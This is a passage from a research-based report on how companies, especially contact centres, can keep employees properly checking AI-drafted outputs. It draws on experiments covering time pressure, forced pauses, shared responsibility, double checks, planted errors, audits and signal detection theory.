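Monitoring accountability raises v, since an employee who may have to explain a check has something to gain from doing it. But the employee still faces the speed target, and the supervisor may look at handling times every day and ask about checks once a month. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. In their model, the harder a task is to measure, the less an employer should reward the tasks that compete with it. This supports relaxing the speed target before adding another duty to explain.

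A company will still need handling times to decide how many people to schedule, but it can use the team's average without setting a target for each person. It could also stop timing employees while they have the customer's file open, though they could manipulate this measure too. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so a few employees could check complex drafts without any speed target.

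Their argument comes from a mathematical model, so it does not show how much checking a particular target displaces. Spatola (2026) describes a similar effect in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece about government use of AI. He argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance, and that agencies should find out whether proper review is realistic under time pressure. A contact centre could do this with little effort by timing a few dozen thorough checks before it sets case targets.

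### Where the saved time goes

Two field experiments at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, show what service workers do when AI takes over part of their work. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution at the start of each chat. Alibaba gave randomly selected agents access to the assistant, and they could use, change or ignore its drafts.

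Chats became shorter and customer ratings rose, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. A contact centre that looked only at handling times and ratings would have missed that the service was not solving noticeably more problems.

Quality fell among the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, whose customers gave lower ratings and came back more often. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and when these top agents used the assistant in a chat, they spent more time away from that chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted the agents' way of working. They doubt that these agents trusted it too much, since the agents used it less than others did and were more sceptical of it. The experiment did not measure how many wrong drafts agents accepted, but it suggests that when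 a tool frees agents' attention in one chat, they can easily shift it to another.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool that conducted whole chats by itself. The experiment ran in August 2024 and covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Workers with the tool supervised it on standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and handled the other chats themselves. They could take over from the AI at any time, and software also alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong.

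The chats that the AI could handle became shorter, but their ratings fell substantially. Workers paid more attention to the chats they handled themselves, leaving them less often and for less time. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality hardly changed.

The pay scheme fits the economists' argument. Workers earned an amount per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus, for chats that only people could handle, while their pay for chats the AI could handle depended on the number of chats. They therefore had more reason to take care over the chats where quality affected their pay. But the volume-based pay applied whether the AI or a person handled the chat, and Wang and colleagues did not vary it, so they cannot show how much it mattered. Workers may instead have turned to the customers who had nobody else to help them.

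The supervisors' effort also depended on when they stepped in. They generally maintained the quality of service when the software handed them a chat because the problem was too difficult for the AI. When it did so because the customer was already annoyed, they sent fewer messages and did less to find information or offer solutions. Supervisors who took over earlier on their own initiative kept up their effort better. A busy supervisor who waits for the alert may spend less time monitoring but have a much harder conversation after taking over.

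In interviews at the Chinese power company's call centre, Qin and colleagues found that employees typed less with the AI tool and had less to remember, because they could scroll up in the transcript to find an address or an identity number. One employee who could not hear a customer through a broken headset followed the call by reading the transcript. But employees also had to learn the tool's weaknesses and rewrite its wordy summaries in the company's standard terms.

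The tool helped least with the most complex work. One employee said it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes of a 30-minute call. When a customer asked about more than 20 electricity meters, the system showed only the current query and cleared the earlier ones. A manager who estimates checking time from short, simple calls will allow too little time for long or complex ones. Qin and colleagues could not say whether the tool increased or reduced the psychological burden overall.

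### Do people follow AI more when they are in a hurry?

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on AI in some tasks, though the effect is not large or universal. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, people moved on average about 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate without time pressure and 54% with it. If someone's first estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, their final estimate would be about 49.6% without time pressure and 50.8% with it.

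Some evidence points the other way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an earlier study in which people with more time were more likely to drop their initial decision and accept the AI's recommendation. This may be because changing one's mind takes effort, so someone in a hurry may stick with their first answer. If they saw the AI's draft before forming an opinion, that answer will be the AI's.

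More time does not always improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants who deliberated longer more often stuck to their own judgement when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. The researchers did not assign deliberation times, so harder questions may explain some of this. Still, a company that gives employees more time should tell them what to look for, or they may spend it on needless rewrites.

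The effects of pressure may also outlast the busy period. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that participants who had worked under time pressure performed much the same later in the study, even when the pressure was gone. If employees behave similarly, those who stop doing checks during a busy morning may not resume them when the afternoon is quiet.

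### Forced pauses and deciding first

A company can also change the software so that accepting a draft takes more thought. Such measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, include checklists, required pauses and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these measures reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of the AI's advice did.

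One of these measures makes people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that this is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In the refund example, an employee would read the customer's message and note "charger missing" before seeing the draft, which would make the omission much easier to spot.

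Deciding first takes time, however. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start than when they had to decide first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports that accuracy was similar. Overreliance among people who decided first also rose slightly under pressure, so deciding first does not fully protect a hurried employee. If reading the file takes 2 minutes, an employee who must do so for all 70 cases would again need to find 140 minutes. A contact centre could require employees to decide first only on complex refunds and high-value claims.

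A short pause is a less demanding way to reduce overreliance on AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 science questions with a simulated AI assistant that was right about 71% of the time. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, some participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making their final choice. The wait reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

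When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to get other participants to take good advice more seriously by making them wait 10 seconds for the AI's answer, with a message that it was thinking. This made little difference. These participants had nothing new to consider while they waited, whereas those given the useful pause already had an answer to examine.

In separate experiments, giving people one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Showing reasons every time generally helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them. A contact centre would struggle to copy this timing, since its employees don't rate their trust after every letter and rarely learn straight away whether a draft was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people used the assistant, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

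A 10-second pause on all 70 drafts would take nearly 12 minutes of the shift, about as long as six proper checks. Pausing only on the 10 complex drafts would take less than 2 minutes. Ten seconds is long enough to reconsider a short science question, but not to open and read a diagnostic report. A pause therefore works best when the relevant line from the file is already next to the draft.

People also tend to dislike the measures that work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. An employee with five open chats may spend the 10 seconds answering another customer, then return and press "approve".

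## Who checks the AI when several people share a case?

When several people share a case, often nobody checks the AI tool's output, because each person can assume that a colleague will. A company can reduce this risk by making one named person responsible for comparing the output with the customer's file. A second checker can also help, but two people who each expect the other to be careful may catch no more errors than one person working alone.

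### How an error gets past three people

Suppose a customer requests a refund for a broken $600 dishwasher. Her message mentions the shop already credited her $150 in March, after a failed repair. An AI tool summarises the request and leaves out the credit. A first-line employee glances at the summary and forwards it, since a specialist will look at the case anyway. The specialist reads the fault report and confirms the machine is beyond repair. The finance team checks the amount against the price list and pays the full $600.

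All three did something useful, but nobody compared the summary with the customer's message. Their work has high task interdependence, meaning each depends on the others' knowledge and skills to do their own job well. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because the company would gain little from dividing the work if the specialist had to reread everything the first-line employee had read.

When employees depend on each other's work, each may feel less responsible for a case because others share it. Psychologists proposed this effect, called diffusion of responsibility, in the 1960s to help explain why bystanders in a group are less likely to help than a lone onlooker. It could explain why the first-line employee only glanced at the summary, but not why the finance team made its mistake if that team never receives the customer's message. A company should find out which documents each person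 can open before it concludes that someone was careless.

### The clinic schedule

Le and Kunz studied interdependence in Study 4. They had 250 online participants play service coordinators at a clinic. A doctor had asked for a short break, but the AI assistant left it out of the schedule, which created a conflict. As in the other experiments, participants read strict or lax instructions about checking, then decided whether to send the schedule to the doctor and the patient. Some also read that their work depended on input from the team and was closely tied to the clinic's workflow. Others read that they worked independently, with only the information in the system.

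Le and Kunz then compared participants' complacency with how willing they said they were to check the AI's output before using it. In the interdependent group, each additional point of complacency went with 0.21 points less willingness (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.07). In the independent group, there was no clear link (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.18).

In their summary for practitioners, Kunz and Le call this the "team trap" and write that willingness declined further when tasks were interdependent. The results do not show a general decline. At average complacency, the interdependent group was 0.06 points more willing to check, a difference well within the margin of error. The regression gives the following estimate for other participants:

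difference in willingness (interdependent − independent) = 0.06 − 0.26 × (complacency − average complacency)

Participants' complacency scores typically differed from the average by about 1.3 points. Interdependence would lower willingness to check by about 0.3 points for a participant 1.3 points above the average, and raise it by about 0.4 points for one 1.3 points below. Interdependence may therefore have made less complacent participants more willing to check, although Le and Kunz did not test this.

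The instructions also told the interdependent group that errors could disrupt the team's operations, while the independent group read that errors would have minimal impact. Higher stakes should make most people more willing to check, so this wording may have hidden a general decline in willingness caused by teamwork.

But the wording could also have produced the result that Le and Kunz found. Careful people have little reason to check when errors hardly matter, so their answers will resemble those of complacent people. If errors matter, careful people may become more willing to check while complacent people do not. Complacency would then make a bigger difference in the interdependent group even if nobody was relying on a colleague. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the interdependence separately.

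Le and Kunz also did not report whether participants expected a colleague to catch the mistake, so diffusion of responsibility is only their interpretation. They did not report how many participants sent the faulty schedule either. People's stated willingness to check is weak evidence of whether they would check with a waiting room full of patients.

### Two people monitoring one system

Researchers have observed actual checking in experiments on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a team than alone. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some did the cross-checking alone and others shared it with a partner.

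Participants in pairs who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined what both partners had found, the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

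An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had a similar result. Participants who heard that a crewmate was monitoring the same process cross-checked it less, unless they also expected feedback on their own monitoring. Participants did not have to explain their checks, so expecting feedback differs from being accountable for monitoring, but both make it harder to leave the checking to a partner without being noticed.

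A simple calculation shows how much a company can lose. If two people check independently and each catches a share p of the errors, then:

share of errors the pair catches = 1 − (1 − p)²

Two people who each catch 70% of the AI's errors would together catch 91%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 45%, they would together catch about 70%, so the company would be paying two people to catch what one could catch alone.

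### The AI tool as a partner

An employee who approves AI drafts shares the work with the tool, even if no colleague is involved. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also loaf when they work with a machine. In the experiment, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the experiment, but the robot missed five defects in the last quarter.

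Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, compared with 3.3 for those working with the robot. Yet both groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same area of each picture and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students with the robot looked without paying full attention. That could be social loafing, but it is hard to rule out that the students had learned to trust the robot's marks because they had always been right. Either way, the result is another reason not to rely on a log of how long employees kept a file open.

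Research on how people assign responsibility is less consistent. Le and Kunz support their argument with a 2024 article by Cooper on responsibility for actions taken on advice. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked people to imagine following bad advice, and found that participants felt less responsible when the advice came from a machine than from a human expert. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, describes an experiment in which people felt less responsible for an outcome when they worked beside a virtual agent that could act, though their brain activity suggested that they were tracking their own actions more closely.

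Observers, however, seem to put most of the responsibility on the person who follows the advice, whether it comes from a human or an AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher numbers put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so participants held the decision-maker slightly more responsible when the adviser was an AI. An employee may therefore feel that the tool shares the blame for a wrong refund while their manager mostly blames the employee.

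### What hospitals have learned from double checks

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. But *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the second nurse checked independently.

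*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 medications to prevent one error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

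Double checks may achieve little partly because staff don't do them properly. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It also distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the second nurse hears the answer and confirms it, though the form can show the same two signatures either way.

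Checking less often may help. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that double checks during drug preparation detected errors more effectively when staff reserved them for high-alert drugs than when they checked every drug. The units may have differed in other ways, but a contact centre has the same reason to be selective, because employees who must countersign every $10 refund will probably soon do it without reading.

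### When a second check is worth the time

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports the most relevant experiments on independent checking. Participants searched simulated X-ray images for a rare letter hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. In one experiment, the second inspectors did not see the first inspector's marks. In the other, they saw marks supposedly made by a colleague, which Cymek had scripted to be perfect until the last quarter, when there were none.

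The table shows how many of nine hidden letters participants found. For the first experiment, it gives the average per quarter, and for the second, the result from the last quarter.

| | Second inspector saw no marks | Second inspector saw marks |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.38 | 6.06 |

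Pairs clearly did better than individuals in both experiments, and hiding the marks made little difference to their combined result. But inspectors in the second experiment were paired only in the analysis, where Cymek combined the results of first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had seen the scripted marks. Pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals, averaging 3.0 against 1.6 in the first experiment and 4.3 against 1.6 in the second. In a contact centre, these would be false rejections.

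Seeing a colleague's result seems to do more harm when people are busy. In earlier experiments described by Cymek, participants checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable colleague's ratings checked much less, while those who didn't see them kept up their effort. In a separate document-checking experiment, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. A contact centre's best employee may therefore make a poor first checker, unless the second checker doesn't know the first one's result.

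Cymek concludes that a second check is most useful when individuals perform far below the required level, when missed errors are much more serious than false alarms, and when checkers have no competing tasks. Contact centres rarely meet the last condition unless they set aside time for second checks.

Whether that time is worth it depends on how many errors remain after the first check. If both people catch the same share of errors and work independently, the cost is:

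time per additional error caught = time per check ÷ (share of drafts with an error × share the first person misses × share the second person catches)

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, each person catches 70% of errors and 3% of drafts contain one. A second person would need about 5.3 hours of checking to catch one error the first person missed. If the company limits second checks to complex claims where 10% of drafts contain an error, the time falls to about 1.6 hours. A second check may be worthwhile for a large refund or a refusal that is hard to reverse, but not for a voucher.

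### Ways to divide the checking

Naming one owner for each case is the most direct way to counter diffusion of responsibility. Kunz and Le recommend individual ownership of AI monitoring, even in collaborative work. They did not test this, but the experiments with individual feedback give it some support. In the dishwasher case, the first-line employee should own the summary because they have the customer's message. They also need the authority to stop the payment. The specialist may then ignore anything outside their own part of the case, so the company should make it easy for anyone to send a case back to its owner.

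Le and Kunz also advise companies to build a culture of shared accountability. They give the example of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Teams, whose users share responsibility for checking the schedules and task lists it produces. This example is hard to reconcile with Study 4, because they think shared responsibility leads people to leave the checking to others. A team can share an interest in catching errors while one person still has to explain how they checked the summary.

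Giving people different checks wastes less effort than having two people repeat the same one. Cymek cites research in which social loafing was greater when team members' contributions duplicated each other. The first-line employee could compare the summary with the customer's message, the specialist could compare the fault with the technician's report, and the finance team could compare the amount with earlier payments. Finance would then have found the $150 credit without seeing the message. However, each fact gets only one check, and some may get none. A manager can look for gaps by asking, for a few finished cases, who compared each fact in the AI summary with an original document.

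For the most serious cases, a second employee can decide without seeing the first one's decision, and should read the file before the AI draft. Two employees who both start from a summary that omits the credit may both miss it, even if neither knows what the other decided. A second AI tool working from the same summary would have the same problem. Independent checks take more time and sometimes produce different answers, so someone must have the authority to settle the disagreement.

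Kunz and Le also suggest rotating the job of overseeing AI, another idea they have not tested. Rotation spreads tiring work and brings in people who have not grown used to the same drafts. But it does not make anyone responsible for a particular case, and a case that changes hands at the end of a shift can easily go unchecked. A company that rotates the job should therefore do so between cases, so that each case has the same owner until it closes.

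### When another company chose the tool

Outsourcing makes shared responsibility harder to manage. A client may choose the AI tool and write the policies it uses, while a contractor's employees approve the tool's drafts. The contractor can train and schedule these employees but may be unable to correct the tool. If employees fix errors without reporting them to the client, the client may never know to have the tool corrected.

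None of the experiments above involved such a contract. The closest evidence comes from *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, which describes a study of 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams. Diffusion of responsibility and a tendency to blame others helped explain why team size and distance affected social loafing. Brainstorming is very different from approving refunds, but a client and a contractor in different countries can easily blame each other.

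They may also have an incentive to do so. In *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions*, people were punished much less for a selfish decision if an adviser had recommended it, even though everyone knew the adviser had a reason to say what the decision-maker wanted to hear. A contractor could similarly blame the client's tool, and the client could blame the employee who pressed "approve".

Suppose the client's tool gives the wrong returns deadline in 2% of drafts. If 200 employees each handle 70 drafts a day, the tool produces 280 wrong drafts daily. Each employee sees only one or two, which may not seem worth reporting. If they catch 80%, 56 customers a day still receive the wrong deadline. Correcting the source of the error would prevent all 280 wrong drafts, including the 224 that employees would otherwise have to fix.

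The contract should therefore name a person at the client who receives reports of AI errors and must answer them by a set date. It should also give employees access to the original records and include checking time in the price of each case, since the contractor must otherwise absorb the cost or let its staff skip checks.

Employees may also answer to two reviewers, such as a team leader who wants short calls and a client's auditor who wants every draft checked. The employer and the client should agree on what counts as a proper check before either reviews an employee's work. They should settle separately who compensates the customer.

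## How can a company keep employees checking when AI errors are rare?

A company can keep employees checking by making the checks quick and by planting known errors in the AI drafts, so that employees who approve drafts without reading them soon face a consequence. Complaints and ordinary audits are rarely enough once a tool is right 99% of the time, because they bring too few missed errors back to the person who missed them. Airports have planted fake threats in baggage scans for years, but the support for planting errors in AI drafts comes from calculations and from experiments with other tasks.

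### Rare errors are easy to miss

Suppose an AI tool improves until only 1 draft in 100 contains an error. An employee who handles 70 drafts a day will then see an error about every day and a half, and everything they read in between suggests that the drafts are fine. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles to argue that oversight will not work if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

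Psychologists have studied this problem with tasks such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has raised the share people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more across many tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

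Older research on vigilance used signals that vanished after a moment, like a blip on a radar screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, by contrast, stays in view until the expert moves on. An AI draft also stays in view, so an employee can miss an error that was on the screen the whole time.

When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that searchers look at fewer objects in each image. An employee who expects no errors may similarly stop halfway through the diagnostic report, or read the line about the power unit and decide it is probably nothing.

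Feedback can make this worse. Earlier studies that Caruso and colleagues review found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Employees who see on a dashboard that their last 200 approvals were correct might therefore stop looking for errors.

Comparing a letter with a file is a different task from searching an image. Le and Kunz's experiments also provide little evidence about rare errors, because at least half of the AI outputs each participant saw were wrong. But according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), language models' fluency makes their errors hard to detect, which is a reason to expect similar trouble with text.

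Ibrahim and colleagues also searched 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate checks. These cases grew in number as AI spread and made up a sustained share of all incidents over the past decade. The incident reports don't show how often people check, because an employee who catches a mistake has no incident to report.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

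As a tool improves, checking its work also brings less benefit. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes this in a mathematical model and tests it with professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI recommendation and works out how likely the candidate is to be good. A right decision is worth 1. Studying the application costs the recruiter C but always leads to the right decision, so the recruiter studies it only if:

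C < probability that the candidate is good < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, the recruiter studies the application when the probability is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise follows the AI. A more accurate AI puts more candidates outside this range, so recruiters accept its remaining mistakes without looking. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, until it becomes so accurate that hardly any mistakes remain.

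For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills test. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate it was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for their own accuracy.

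Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its recommendations more often. They were also less accurate, but this difference was statistically significant only on a measure that took recruiters' confidence into account, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions.

Collins (2024) estimates in *Human-AI collaboration*, from the published results, that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters who overruled it would have done better by always following it, because they must have rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

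Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters read that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, whereas the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may explain part of the result.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that people put less effort into checking a tool they believe is good, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. Even the stronger AI was wrong in 15% of cases, far more often than a company would tolerate in refund letters.

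### When is a check worth the employee's time?

A simpler model shows what happens with AI drafts. Imagine an employee moved only by consequences. They check a draft if:

p × d × s × F > c

Here p is the share of drafts that contain an error, d is the chance that a check finds the error, and s is the chance that the company traces a missed error to the employee. F is the number of minutes the employee loses to a traced error, and c is the number of minutes a check takes. The left side is the time a check saves the employee on average.

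Suppose a check takes half a minute, enough to compare a refund amount with a receipt, and finds 80% of errors. If an error is traced to an employee, they spend an hour correcting the case and explaining it to a reviewer. For simplicity, the example assumes that complaints never lead back to the employee and that reviewers find every error in the cases they audit, so s is the share of cases audited.

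| Error rate | Share of cases audited | Minutes of trouble an average check saves | Does the employee check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.24 | No |
| 5% | 25% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 1% | 25% | 0.12 | No |
| 1% | 100% | 0.48 | No |

At an error rate of 5%, the company needs to audit about 21% of cases to make checking worthwhile for this employee. At 1%, even auditing every case would not give the employee enough reason to check.

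The company could instead raise the penalty for a traced error. With a 25% audit and an error rate of 1%, F would have to exceed 250 minutes, which is more than four hours of trouble for one missed error. A penalty that harsh may frighten employees into hiding mistakes or rejecting correct drafts. Making checks quicker is safer. If the software shows the relevant line from the file beside the draft and a check takes only six seconds, a 25% audit is enough.

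Planted errors give employees another reason to check, because the company knows where they are and can follow up every one. If it plants errors in 0.8% of drafts, they add:

0.008 × 0.8 × 1 × 60 = 0.384 minutes

The 25% audit of genuine errors adds another 0.12 minutes, bringing the total to 0.504 minutes, just above the half-minute a check takes. An employee with 70 drafts a day would see a planted error about every two days.

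In this model, planted errors can also replace most of the auditing. Planting errors in 1% of drafts and auditing 5% of cases gives the same total of 0.504, and reviewers read only a fifth as many cases.

The company should first decide whether it wants these checks. At an error rate of 1%, employees have to check 125 drafts to catch one error, which takes about an hour. That is too long to spend preventing a $5 voucher mistake, but probably not too long to spend preventing a wrong refusal to repair a television.

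Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get the best results from a lower-quality AI because people pay more attention to it, but the model does not justify trying this in a contact centre. If a tool makes errors in 5% of drafts, and employees check every draft but miss a fifth of the errors, 1% of drafts go out wrong. With a better tool that makes errors in 1% of drafts, the same share goes out wrong without any time spent on checking. If employees also check the better tool's drafts, and again miss a fifth of the errors, only 0.2% go out wrong.

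### What the model leaves out

Many employees check AI answers out of professional pride, even if nobody would trace a mistake to them. Others fear blame so much that they would find a missed error worse than an hour of extra work. The model describes when a company can no longer rely on audits alone, but it doesn't predict how much employees will actually check.

An employee who has never heard of a colleague's case being audited may also believe that s is zero, whatever the company has announced. A planted error that they miss corrects this belief quickly, and probably better than a quarterly report on audit results does.

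The model also treats d as fixed, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that even people who look will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A stronger incentive can only partly make up for this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but how often a target appeared affected their search more than the reward did.

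Error rates also vary between drafts. Suppose the overall error rate is 1%, and half of all errors are in the 10% of drafts based on long diagnostic reports. Those drafts have an error rate of 5%, which makes them worth checking under a 25% audit. Employees who know which drafts are risky may therefore keep checking them, but they would still miss the other half of the errors.

The result depends heavily on how long a check takes. If it takes two minutes, as in the earlier example of a busy shift, the company would have to plant errors in about 3.9% of drafts alongside a 25% audit. Employees would then see almost four planted errors for every genuine one, and might reasonably complain that the company was wasting their time.

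### How to tell whether the checks work

The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective human oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A company cannot show that impact by listing its precautions. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such checklists with tests of whether people detect and override wrong outputs. An auditor can quickly confirm that employees attended training, but a proper test takes time and expertise, and the company may have to repeat it when the tool changes.

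A test has to count false rejections as well as the errors that employees catch. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend signal detection theory for this purpose. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error. The usual formulas are:

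sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct drafts rejected)

response bias = −½ × [z(share of errors caught) + z(share of correct drafts rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive bias means the person is reluctant to reject drafts.

In the earlier example, two employees each checked 1,000 drafts, 30 of which contained errors. The first caught 20 errors and needlessly rewrote 50 drafts, while the second caught 22 and needlessly rewrote 400. Their sensitivity scores are about 2.1 and 0.8, and their bias scores are 0.6 and −0.2. The second employee catches slightly more errors only because they reject so many drafts. More pressure to find errors would not help this employee, but practice with difficult cases might.

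*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used signal detection theory in two online experiments to measure how well people checked information that an AI system had extracted, so the method isn't limited to X-ray images. However, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong, which can be difficult when a refund depends on judgement.

The most demanding standard described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is that people and AI together should do better than either alone. By Collins's estimates, the recruiters with the stronger AI did not meet this standard. A contact centre can apply it by comparing the number of wrong letters that would have gone out if employees had approved every draft unchanged with the number that went out after their changes. If the second number isn't lower, the checks are taking up employees' time without protecting customers.

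Ordinary audits sample too few interactions to show reliably whether an individual employee checks AI drafts. In ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care?*, Anshuman Singh, chief executive of the service provider HGS UK, says that traditional contact centres audit 1% to 3% of interactions. If an employee receives 1,000 drafts with 20 errors, a 2% audit sample covers 20 drafts and includes 0.4 errors on average. About two times in three, the sample includes no errors, so the audit comes back clean even if the employee never checks.

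The sample is more useful for a whole department. If 40 employees each handle 1,000 drafts, their audit samples together include about 16 errors. After five rounds, or about three and a half months at 70 drafts a day each, the samples would include about 80 errors. If employees caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 9 percentage points. Reviewers need the original drafts to measure the catch rate, because the finished letters no longer contain the errors that employees corrected.

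Planted errors give a faster estimate, but they still don't allow quick judgements about individuals. At a rate of 0.8%, an employee would see about 8 planted errors in 1,000 drafts. If one employee catches 80% of errors on average and another catches 60%, the better one would be ahead after 1,000 drafts about 73% of the time, level 15% and behind 12%. A manager can discuss a single missed error with an employee immediately, but should wait several months before comparing two employees' results.

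Reviewers can miss errors too, and the errors left for them to find are even rarer. If 2% of drafts contain an error and employees catch 80% of these, only about 1 approved letter in 250 is wrong. A reviewer who reads hundreds of correct letters may start to skim, just as the employees did, so the company should plant errors in the reviewers' samples as well.

### Planted threats at airports

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airports do this to improve detection of real threats, which are rare, and to identify screeners who miss too many. Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

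*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a screener spots an inserted threat, the software immediately tells them it was a test. If their results for a month fall below a set standard, they have to take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among letters shaped like L. Only 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. About half of the students also completed a version with 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a T, which the software pointed out after the student answered. The other students got their extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T.

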